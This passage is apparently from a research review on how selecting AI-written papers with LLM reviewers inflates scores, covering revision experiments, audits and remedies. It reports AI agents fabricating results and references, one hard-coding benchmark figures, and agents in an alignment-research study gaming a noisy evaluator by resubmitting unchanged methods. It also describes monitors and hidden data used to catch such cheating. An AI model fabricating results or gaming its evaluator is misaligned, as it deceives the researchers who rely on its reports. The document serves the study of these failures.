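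The experiment also included a second judge, a copy of the same model that saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation. With GPT-3.5, this judge's scores stayed close to the human ratings. The inflation therefore came mostly from the history that the author and judge shared rather than from a fixed preference of the model. When the author and judge saw different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. Each setting had only 23 essays, though, so the gap may have shrunk without disappearing.

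Human raters and the GPT-3.5 judge agreed most on grammar and punctuation, where both gave steadily higher ratings. For depth, detail and style, human ratings levelled off after one round or later fell. A revision loop may therefore keep making real but minor corrections while the judge also gives higher scores for deeper improvements that readers don't see.

AppliedScientist's reviewer has no memory of earlier rounds, which removes this cause of inflation. The agents in HLER share a record of the run, so its reviewer may be more prone to it. But a reviewer without memory can still make the same errors in every round. A result from GPT-3.5 on short essays also may not hold for current models that review whole papers.

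The table sets the six experiments side by side. Changes in score are on ten-point scales.

| Study | Revisions | What the system could change | Who scored the versions | Checks from outside the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and colleagues | 5 | Code, experiments and text | The guiding reviewer | Stanford Reviewer, in one condition | +1.16 at the best revision, or +0.65 from Stanford Reviewer |
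| Hatzel and colleagues | 10 | Text, with cosmetic edits in the main setting | The guiding reviewer | None | 36% rose and 22% fell, against 27% and 28% without edits |
| Baumann and colleagues | 1 | Text | Three AI reviewers | An analysis of changes in wording | +0.45 |
| *LLM-REVal* | Up to 5 | Text, with predicted results | The guiding reviewer | People compared passages | +0.30 and +0.36 after one revision |
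| Zhu and Wang | Usually 2 or 3 rounds | Analyses and text | The guiding reviewer, on the same model as the writer | None of the scores | +1.5 at the final draft |
| Pan and colleagues | 5 | Essay text | The guiding judge | People, and a judge without the history | With GPT-3.5, human ratings fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high |

The two largest gains come from the systems that could run new analyses, as one would expect if evidence improves papers more than wording does. But in both studies, a reviewer's own verdicts may have helped select the drafts that were reported, and neither study re-scored unrevised papers for comparison. Their larger gains could reflect better research, more generous measurement or both.

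## What audits find in the papers that survive

The revision experiments judged papers mainly by their manuscripts. Auditors also check the code, logs and references behind a finished paper, so they can find flaws that a manuscript reviewer let through. Several teams have audited machine-written papers since early 2025. These audits show what kinds of flaws get past review, but few include the data needed to tell whether selection made those flaws more common.

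### ResearchArena's 117 papers

The largest of these audits, by Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, covers the 117 ResearchArena papers. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, at a cost of about $9 per paper. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5.

Each paper went through three assessments. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscript. The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers, including their own, with read-only access to the code, logs and raw results. Finally, two of the researchers together checked each paper against its files. They concentrated on integrity because they could compare reported numbers with the result files, whereas novelty is a matter of opinion. They could see the AI reviews, so their judgement was not fully independent.

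### How well the manuscript reviewer separates papers

To calibrate the Stanford tool, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. In human reviewers' scores, the gap between the same two groups was 1.52 points. Part of the human gap exists because the conference used those scores to make its decisions. But the tool's gap is also small compared with the standard deviation of its scores, which is about 0.7. If the scores are roughly normal, a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

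The tool doesn't give an accept or reject decision, so the researchers inferred one from the wording of each review, counting "borderline accept" as acceptance. By this measure, it would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. If a reviewer with these acceptance rates for good and bad papers screened the earlier pool, in which 5% of papers are good, 7% of the papers it accepted would be good.

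Claude Code's papers had an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human ICLR submissions at the conference's usual mix of accepted and rejected papers. Because there were only 39 Claude Code papers, their average has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, which makes it compatible with the averages of both the accepted and the rejected human papers. But 41% of Claude Code's papers received a recommendation to accept, compared with 60% of human submissions, a difference that a system selecting on the score would not detect.

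Vats and colleagues appear to have used the same tool as their held-out reviewer. The average score it gave rose by 0.65 points after revision, more than twice the gap between accepted and rejected conference papers. Noise in conference decisions shrinks that gap, but the comparison suggests that a paper's score can rise for reasons largely unrelated to whether a conference would accept it.

### What the code and logs revealed

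When the reviewers could see the code and results, Claude Code's papers averaged 4.60, Codex's 4.51 and Kimi Code's 3.38. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09.

How far the scores dropped depends on the reviewer. Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2 even with the code available, higher than the Stanford tool's average, while Codex gave them 2.9. The differences between the three sets of papers are better evidence than the size of the drop, since the same three reviewers scored them all.

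The researchers checked the papers themselves and found large differences in how each agent's papers failed. The table shows the share of each agent's 39 papers that had each problem.

| Problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
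| Experiments depart from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex made few false claims partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its papers as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent only 4.1 hours per paper, compared with 13 for Claude Code. In one Kimi Code paper, the benchmark figures were hard-coded, and the code generated each run's "results" by sampling around them.

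Some flaws got past reviewers who could open the files. One Claude Code paper on compilers reports testing 87 benchmark programs, but its files support only 20. The three reviewers with access to those files gave it an average score of 5.33, above the 4.60 average for Claude Code's papers, although their instructions were to automatically reject papers with such mismatches. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial study in which some AI reviewers raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

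Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a top venue. The highest average score from the artifact-aware reviewers was 6.0, and their guidelines set the acceptance score at 8. The researchers also conclude that the papers are far below human-written work, but this is less well supported because nobody gave human-written papers an artifact-aware review. Some conference papers would presumably also lose points if a reviewer opened their code.

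### Self-review and strict or lenient reviewers

Before any of these assessments, each paper had gone through its agent's own review gates, with up to three rounds of revision at each stage. The table gives the average change in the agent's score per round.

| Stage | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | +0.4 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| Experiments | +2.0 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Paper | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.6 |

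Zhang and colleagues read these figures as evidence that self-review works for ideas and experiments but does little for writing. The claim about writing fits only Claude Code, since the other two agents' paper scores rose in more than 60% of rounds. Higher scores are also weak evidence that the work improved, because only low-scoring work entered revision and some scores would have risen on a second reading even without changes.

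Papers can still have major flaws after their scores rise. Kimi Code's scores for its own experiments rose in 91% of revision rounds, yet 82% of its papers had underpowered experiments and 77% did not match their code or results. The revisions may have removed more flaws than remained, but the study reports no flaw rates for the versions before revision.

Codex was a much harsher reviewer than Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to general strictness rather than favouritism, and note that Kimi Code did not rate its own papers highest.

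This explanation fits Codex's reviews less well. Codex gave its own papers an average score of 3.9 and Claude Code's papers 2.9, while the other two reviewers preferred Claude Code's papers. Codex may favour its own style of research. It may also penalise mismatches between paper and code more heavily than the other reviewers do, and its own papers had few of them. If a system kept only one agent's papers, the choice of agent would depend on which reviewer the system used.

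### Picking the best of three

ResearchArena released every paper with its manuscript-only and artifact-aware scores, so readers can simulate selection using the manuscript-only scores and check the result against the artifact-aware ones. Suppose a system keeps whichever of an agent's three papers on a topic the Stanford tool scored highest, breaking ties at random. The table shows how much higher the selected papers score than the same agent's average paper.

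| Papers by | Rise in manuscript-only score | Rise in artifact-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kimi Code | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| All three agents | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Across the 39 sets of three papers, selection raises the score used for selecting by 0.5 points and the artifact-aware score by about 0.1 points (margin of error 0.2). If the artifact-aware score is a fair proxy for quality, most of the rise in the selection score is inflation. Selecting by threshold gives a similar result. The eight Claude Code papers that received 6 or more from the Stanford tool scored 0.95 points higher than the agent's other papers on that tool, but only 0.19 points higher on artifact-aware review.

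One paper accounts for the negative figure in the table. The Stanford tool gave its highest score among all 39 Kimi Code papers, 5.3, to a paper on privacy in compressed models. All three artifact-aware reviewers gave it 0, a score their guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work. Without the set of three papers it came from, Kimi Code's winners would have beaten its average paper by 0.1. Choosing the best of all 39 by manuscript score would have selected this paper, though a single case doesn't show how often selection picks a paper like it.

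Choosing topics by manuscript score would have worked badly too. Papers on datasets and benchmarks had the highest manuscript-only average, 5.79, but their artifact-aware average was 4.22, close to the overall average of 4.17. Papers on probabilistic methods averaged a middling 4.92 from the Stanford tool but had the highest artifact-aware average, 4.74. These rankings are rough because each topic had only nine papers.

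Three candidates are too few to show whether quality eventually falls as the pool grows. The artifact-aware scores also come from AI reviewers, which overlooked or excused the compiler paper's inflated benchmark count. In both kinds of review, the AI reviewers gave papers credit for honestly reporting negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. If that credit is undeserved, even the small rise in artifact-aware scores may overstate the benefit of selection.

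### An early audit of The AI Scientist

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, February 2025) reports an independent test of The AI Scientist's template version. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The AI Scientist attempted twelve ideas, ten of its own and two supplied by the researchers. Coding errors stopped five, and the other seven became papers at about $6 each.

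Four of the seven papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to test several settings of a shortcut for evaluating models, but the system's code kept the setting fixed at one value and did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The shortcut then appeared to perform better than the standard method, which is impossible by design. A system that picks experiments by their results would tend to select experiments with this sort of mistake.

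The system did almost no selection. It classed all twelve ideas as novel, including well-known techniques, and Beel and colleagues found that its ratings for interest and feasibility had no apparent effect on what it did next. Its share of flawed papers, four out of seven, is therefore close to the rate expected without selection by a reviewer. With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 84%.

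The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. Its objections were often fair, such as its criticism of the reliance on one small dataset, but it missed the most serious flaws, including the faulty results. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which human reviewers had accepted. A reviewer like this, if used to screen papers, would block most good ones along with most bad ones. It would not help in choosing among the seven, since it gave them all the same verdict.

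All 117 ResearchArena runs ended in a finished paper, whereas five of twelve ideas crashed in the earlier test. That test used a strict GPT-4o reviewer, while the newer reviewers accept about half of the papers that conferences had rejected. The early papers also had obvious flaws, such as missing figures and a section that read "Conclusions Here", while Claude Code's papers averaged about 4,000 words, five figures and six tables. Mismatched results remain common in papers by two of the three newer agents. As obvious flaws disappear, people who read only the manuscript have fewer clues to flaws in the code.

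### Tests against human reviewers

Also in 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI Scientist papers to an ICLR workshop. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper if the developers had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The developers' own researchers also judged that it met the workshop's standard, but not the main conference's.

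The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance of acceptance, the probability of at most one being accepted would have been about 22%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the papers were as good as the average submission. People had also hand-picked the three papers.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. DeepReviewer, an automated reviewer, gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, against 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems. Starting from a published paper could explain much of the gain, and Miyai and colleagues present it as the system's main advantage. Their own inspection and outside reviews still found important limitations. The risks they list include hacking of review scores, misread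 results and invented descriptions that are hard to detect.

The system's search rule can also produce false improvements before any reviewer sees the paper. The system modifies its method up to 50 times and stops as soon as a version beats the original. If each change is worthless but has an independent 5% chance of winning by luck, the system finds a winner 92% of the time. A reviewer who reads only about the successful version has no reason to suspect that it won by luck.

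Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, allows a larger comparison between AI and human scores. Of its 253 papers, 79 passed the AI reviewers' cut-off of 4.0 on a six-point scale. Human experts reviewed these without seeing the AI reviews, and the conference accepted 48. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed from the experts' scores by about one point on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's differed by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected it showed only the favourable results.

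These figures imply that the papers that passed the gate were overrated. Gemini gave the highest scores of the three and could not give more than 6. If it scored the 79 papers at least as high as the experts did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. Each of those papers had an AI average of at least 4.0, which would be too high by at least 0.7 points on average. Some of that gap is due to Gemini's generally high scoring, and some probably comes from selecting on the scores. Separating the two would require human scores for a sample of the 174 papers that failed.

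*The Denario project* (2025) reports that a paper by its research system received the maximum score at the conference. But the system's developers thought the results could be substantially improved, because the work used a very limited dataset and only five passes of training.

The organisers also searched the web for every reference in the 253 papers, and the search flagged at least one as problematic in 56% of the papers. Papers whose authors reported almost no human contribution at any stage made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of acceptances. The organisers take this as a sign that better papers tended to involve more human work. It doesn't show that the human work made them better, because authors reported their own involvement, and those who did more may also have had better ideas or chosen their submissions more carefully.

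### What the discarded papers would show

An audit of surviving papers shows which flaws the reviewers let through. Auditors miss some flaws, so the rate they find is a minimum. The audit cannot show whether the reviewers passed flawed papers more or less readily than sound ones. If 30% of survivors are flawed, the system may have produced few flawed papers that its reviewers favoured, or many that its reviewers mostly rejected.

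Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and keeps 50, of which 15 are flawed. The table gives three results that auditors might find among the discarded papers.

| Flawed among the discarded | Flawed before selection | Chance that a flawed paper was kept | Chance that a sound paper was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 59% | 2.6% | 8.4% |

In the first row, selection nearly doubled the share of flawed papers, and in the last it halved it. An audit of the 50 survivors would find the same 15 flawed papers each time. The general rule is

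odds of a flaw after selection = odds before selection × (chance that a flawed paper is kept / chance that a sound paper is kept).

The ratio in brackets measures what the reviewer did, and estimating it requires data on discarded papers.

Auditors could read a random sample of about 120 kept papers and 120 discarded ones. If 30% of kept papers and 15% of discarded ones were flawed, a sample that size would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should not know which papers the system kept, since that could affect how hard they look for faults. They would also need the logs, because Luo and colleagues found that some faults leave little trace in the manuscript.

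If the auditors also had each paper's reviewer score, they could estimate how quality changes with rank. The earlier formula for the best of n drafts would then give the winner's expected quality for any smaller pool, without new runs. The highest ranks would need the closest attention, so in a pool of 1,000 papers, auditors should read all ten in the top 1% and sample the rest.

A revision loop discards earlier drafts instead of rival papers. Auditing the first and last version of each paper would show how many flaws revision removed and how many it introduced. Ideas and experiments that a system dropped early have no paper to audit, so developers would have to let a random sample of them continue to a finished paper. At $9 to $15 each, these papers would cost little compared with the experts' time.

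Few developers publish the material needed for such an audit. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 16 disclose how they selected results, but auditors can learn only the selection rule from this disclosure and still can't examine the papers that were rejected. In 2025, Beel and colleagues asked for research systems to publish logs of abandoned runs.

Agents4Science has made all its submissions public, including the 174 that its AI reviewers turned down. If 30% of the 79 papers that passed were flawed, compared with 15% of the rest, an audit of all 253 would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The organisers already have data on bad references because their automated check covered every paper. Comparing how often the check flagged papers on each side of the 4.0 cut-off would show whether the AI reviewers favoured papers with bad references or screened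 them out.

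## Which changes to selection reduce the damage

A remedy for one part of reviewer error can leave the other parts unchanged or give them more influence. Most trials so far have used short answers or benchmark scores instead of whole papers. With papers, the largest requirement is usually the expert time needed to find out which ones are good.

### A fresh score for the winner

The remedy that takes the least work is to review the winning draft again and report only the new score. The winner was chosen partly because noise raised its first score. Noise in the new review had no influence on the choice, so the new score doesn't have the same upward bias. Reporting the higher of the two scores would bring the bias back.

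AI agents sometimes exploit this luck on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in language models, and a separate evaluator scored each method. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and one of those resubmissions reached the top three.

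A fresh review doesn't remove persistent error. In the earlier example where persistent error made up half of the variance in scores, a fresh review would lower the lead of the top-scoring draft of twenty from 1.87 to 1.40 standard deviations, but only 0.47 of the remaining 1.40 would be due to quality.

Re-scoring also comes too late to change which draft won. If the system reviewed all twenty drafts enough times to average out the noise, the winner's quality would rise from 0.47 to 0.54. Its persistent error would also rise, from 0.93 to 1.08, because the reviewer's fixed preferences would have more influence on which draft won. When most of the error is persistent, repeatedly reviewing every draft therefore gains little for the work involved, whereas one new review of the winner takes almost no work.

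### More reviewers

Different reviewers can cancel some of each other's persistent errors. Suppose k reviewers have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average error is

σ²(c + (1 − c)/k).

Adding reviewers to the panel shrinks the term (1 − c)/k but leaves c unchanged. The formula also applies to repeated reviews by one reviewer, where c is the share of that reviewer's error that persists from one review to the next.

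In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges. The formula gives 0.21 + 0.79/10 = 0.289, so averaging all ten leaves 29% of one judge's error variance, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The panel reduces error variance about as much as 3.5 independent judges would, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 4.8.

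AI reviewers of papers may share more of their errors. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the earlier model, paper quality accounts for about 0.23 of that, and errors account for 51% of the variance in GPT-5.1's scores and 90% of the variance in Claude's. The remaining 0.26 of the correlation implies an error correlation of 0.26/√(0.51 × 0.90), or about 0.38, although 60 papers are too few for a firm estimate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine LLM judges were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, which also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4.

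The table applies the formula to the best of a hundred drafts when a single review has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Gains and inflation are in standard deviations of quality.

| Reviews averaged for each draft | Error variance left | Quality gain | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 10, with error correlation 0.4 | 46% | 1.63 | 2.24 |
| 10, with error correlation 0.21 | 29% | 1.84 | 1.59 |
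| 10, independent | 10% | 2.20 | 0.66 |

Even at a correlation of 0.4, the panel improves the winner by 30%, but it requires 1,000 reviews instead of 100. The extra reviews are probably worthwhile when the alternative is to write more drafts, since going from 100 drafts to 1,000 with one reviewer would raise the gain only to 1.62.

It is hard to choose a panel of judges that make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer, which favours mixing developers, but also among more accurate models, which are the ones someone choosing a panel would want. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of LLM judges are correlated with those of another kind of scoring model. In *Nine Judges*, the best single judge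 beat the whole panel, because the majority vote combined its verdicts with those of weaker judges that mostly repeated each other. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested selection by panels of reward models, including reranking of finished answers. The panels reduced overoptimization, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. They didn't eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. In a training experiment with a panel in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy also eventually fell while the panel's score kept rising.

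The variance formula doesn't account for rare flaws that every reviewer misses. If ten reviewers all reward a draft for testing a classifier on its training images, their average still contains the full reward. Averaging also narrows the spread of the other drafts' scores, so the flawed draft's score stands out more. Disagreement between reviewers wouldn't reveal the flaw, because it contains no information about errors that all the reviewers share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

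### A reviewer the system never sees

A held-out reviewer can show how much of a high score comes from errors it doesn't share with the guiding reviewer, though it doesn't improve the selection. If the two reviewers' errors are equally large and have a correlation of c, the held-out reviewer overrates the winner by c times as much as the guiding reviewer does.

In the single-review row of the table, the guiding reviewer scores the winner 5.0 standard deviations above average. With c = 0.4, a held-out reviewer would score it about 2.8 above. The difference of 2.2 is error peculiar to the guiding reviewer. The winner's real lead is 1.25, so more than half of the held-out reviewer's figure is error the two reviewers share. Shared error may also have raised Stanford Reviewer's scores for AppliedScientist's revisions.

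A held-out score stops being a fair test once someone uses it to choose. If a developer tries twenty equally good versions of a system and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score will on average be too high by 1.87 standard deviations of its noise. Chen and colleagues used scores on a hidden benchmark to pick the method for their final tests, so from then on they treated that benchmark as part of the selection. The final tests included Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and they did not use its results to choose anything.

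Using a held-out reviewer takes one review per finished paper. It is harder to keep developers from tuning the system in response to those reviews. A developer who does so needs a new held-out reviewer, preferably one whose errors differ from those of both earlier reviewers.

### Selecting less

Another approach is to leave the reviewer's errors uncorrected and limit how far the system can exploit them. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the hacking threshold, which is the candidate count at which further selection would add no quality. It uses a sample of outputs with both the reviewer's score and the true quality, converts the scores to ranks, and solves for the threshold.

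HedgeTune can also tune two softer rules. One of them, soft best-of-n, picks a candidate at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its score. The influence of the score is adjustable, from a purely random pick to always taking the top score. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with corrupted top scores, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n when the pool had about 50 or more candidates.

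Best-of-Poisson keeps the top-scoring candidate but varies the size of the pool. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and generates that many candidates. Its average score is very close to the highest possible for a given divergence from unselected output, and only μ needs tuning. The randomness does not itself protect against reviewer error. In the earlier example with five outputs, the best setting averages nine candidates and reaches a quality of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for a fixed pool of eight.

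In the trials with trained reward models, tuning stopped each method near its peak performance. Where the reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection.

For papers, true quality scores are hard to obtain. If experts audited 200 randomly chosen drafts, only about two would come from the top 1% of reviewer scores, but that 1% supplies nearly two thirds of the winners in pools of a hundred. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the true scores, but on papers such a judge might share the errors of the reviewer used for selection.

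Gui and colleagues tested tail calibration, which uses labelled data to decide whether to limit the number of candidates. The method splits the labelled problems into two halves. If the top-ranked answers in one half are worse than average, it caps the candidate count at the value that works best for that half, then checks on the other half whether the cap helps. If those answers are not worse than average, it leaves the count unchanged.

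Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, the caps on candidate count raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. In the six combinations with bad top-ranked answers, the gain was 9.2 points. A soft rule did about as well, so tail calibration is mainly useful for identifying where selection fails. It can't show whether selection is reliable in pools larger than those examined.

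A comparable check on papers could use the previous section's plan to audit 240 papers and compare top-scoring drafts with the rest. At four hours per audit and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, the audits would cost $144,000. The drafts would add a few thousand dollars. Many later projects could use the result, but a new writing model or reviewer could make it out of date.

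A developer who can't afford audits can still keep candidate pools small. In the normal model, choosing from ten drafts gives about 60% of the quality gain of choosing from a hundred, and the smaller pool is much less likely to contain a rare flaw.

### Penalizing unfamiliar drafts

Pessimism lowers the scores of candidates that the reviewer is likely to misjudge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues call their version caution. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, and the system subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the score.

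The method needs no correct answers for training, and at selection time it takes about as much compute as scoring each candidate again. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, even though its network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than applying the penalty, so the penalty only limits the damage from a bad scorer.

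In one published example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer was long and lacked the required format for the final number, which probably made it look unfamiliar to the network. Unfamiliarity is a useful signal in school mathematics, where sloppy format and wrong answers may go together, but a fabricated result in a standard results table would look familiar.

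Applying this method to research papers raises two further problems. It needs the reviewer's internal features, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. A paper can also be unfamiliar because it is original, so a penalty tuned on typical drafts would count against originality, which a reviewer should reward.

No limit on selection can clean up what a gate has already let through. Wachi and colleagues prove this for filters followed by ranking. If a share κ of the outputs that pass the filter are bad, the chance of selecting a bad one is at most

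κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the ranking concentrates on particular outputs and equals 1 for a random pick. If 1% of the drafts that pass are flawed and C is held at 2, the chance stays below 11% for any pool size. If 30% are flawed, a random pick is already flawed 30% of the time, and only a better check can lower that.

### Checking the work before choosing

Artifact-aware review removes errors that reviewers share only because they all read just the manuscript. Luo and colleagues measured how often an auditor model flagged projects that had selected experiments based on their test results. Suppose 30% of a system's papers have this problem, and a gate rejects every paper the auditor flags.

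| What the auditor reads | Papers rejected | Affected share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 27% | 28% |
| Paper, logs and code | 39% | 16% |

With logs and code, the gate nearly halves the problem. It also rejects 27% of the sound papers, which the system must replace at $9 to $15 each. That is cheap compared with expert audits, so even an imperfect check makes sense as an early gate. But its verdict is still a model's opinion, and a system that revises papers until the auditor passes them could learn to satisfy the auditor without making the papers sound.

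Rerunning experiments with new random seeds reduces the effect of luck on the results themselves. In the earlier example, the luckiest of twelve equally good variants beat the average by about 1.6 percentage points. Suppose the system reruns the top three with five new seeds each and picks the one with the highest new average. This takes 15 extra runs and reduces the winner's apparent lead to about 0.4 points. A final set of runs used only for reporting would remove the remaining bias. The system must average all the new runs, because keeping only the best one would select for luck again. New seeds can't expose a bug that affects every run.

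### Letting measured outcomes decide

Chen and colleagues went further and used benchmark results to guide the research. They studied ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model with each one, and submitted the models for scoring. All five could read each other's results and build on the best-scoring methods. This deep search with strong selection gave the agents many opportunities to overfit the benchmarks.

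The researchers took several precautions:

- **Several benchmarks at once.** Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks. For each, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so it loses to one that closes 30% of each.
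- **A capability check.** They disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
- **Hidden data.** The agents never saw the test examples, and their instructions never mentioned the held-out benchmark. The operating system blocked access to its data.
- **Code monitors.** One model checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the code with the agent's written description of the method.
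- **A write-up before the results.** The agent had to write that description before training, and nobody could change it afterwards to suit the outcome.

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over, which is direct evidence that the first precaution mattered. The other precautions weren't tested separately.

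The leaderboard scores are still too high. As Chen and colleagues point out, each winning method was the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would exceed the true score by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

This approach needs a measurable outcome, and a benchmark is itself a proxy. Some benchmarks in the study use an LLM to grade answers, so the results still depend partly on a model's opinion. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog (August 2026), says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The retitled paper drops "objective" and refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance.

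The study also did not compare an LLM reviewer's choices with measured outcomes. Its records would allow this, because each of the 1,601 methods has a write-up that predates the results. An LLM reviewer could rank the write-ups, and researchers could check how often the top-ranked methods worked.

### Publishing what the system discarded

Disclosing how a result was selected lets readers correct for selection error, though it doesn't remove the error. A gain of 1.6 percentage points, for example, is less convincing if it was the best of twelve variants. Readers need the candidate count at each step, the number of revision rounds, the selection rule and the spread of scores, including those of discarded candidates. A developer can generate this information automatically, with little expense beyond storage.

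Auditors also need the logs of discarded runs. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers, and that they actively audit them.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing system that treats LLM reviews as advice and requires a human owner, who can refuse, to approve the work at eight points, from the scope to the final release. The system also logs its decisions and links each reported number to the code and data behind it. In a small test with two commercial models, up to 25% of citations were fabricated without the system's evidence rules and none with them. The test covered only citations, so it doesn't show whether the human approvals lead to better choices. The approvals also take up time that automation was supposed to save.

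### Good work that looks unusual

Many of these remedies make selection stricter, which could also eliminate good but unusual work. Suppose a reviewer scores unconventional papers one standard deviation too low. If a system keeps the top half of its drafts, an unconventional draft has a 16% chance of surviving, about a third that of an equally good conventional draft. If the system keeps only the top 5%, the chance falls to 0.4%, about a twelfth that of the conventional draft. A larger panel doesn't help if its members share the same taste, and a penalty for unfamiliarity makes the problem worse.

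Selecting on measured outcomes offers some protection, because an unusual method that works can score well without a reviewer's approval. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could pursue only methods an LLM judge rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods were much more novel than before and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. On Petri, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Two runs are too few to establish whether novelty helps, but they show that a search restricted to novel methods can find competitive ones.

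Where no outcome is available, a system could fill a few places at random from the drafts that pass an artifact check. If 5% of those drafts are good, most of the places would go to mediocre papers, and five random places would have a 23% chance of including at least one good draft. But the random picks would give auditors some finished papers that the reviewer had scored low.
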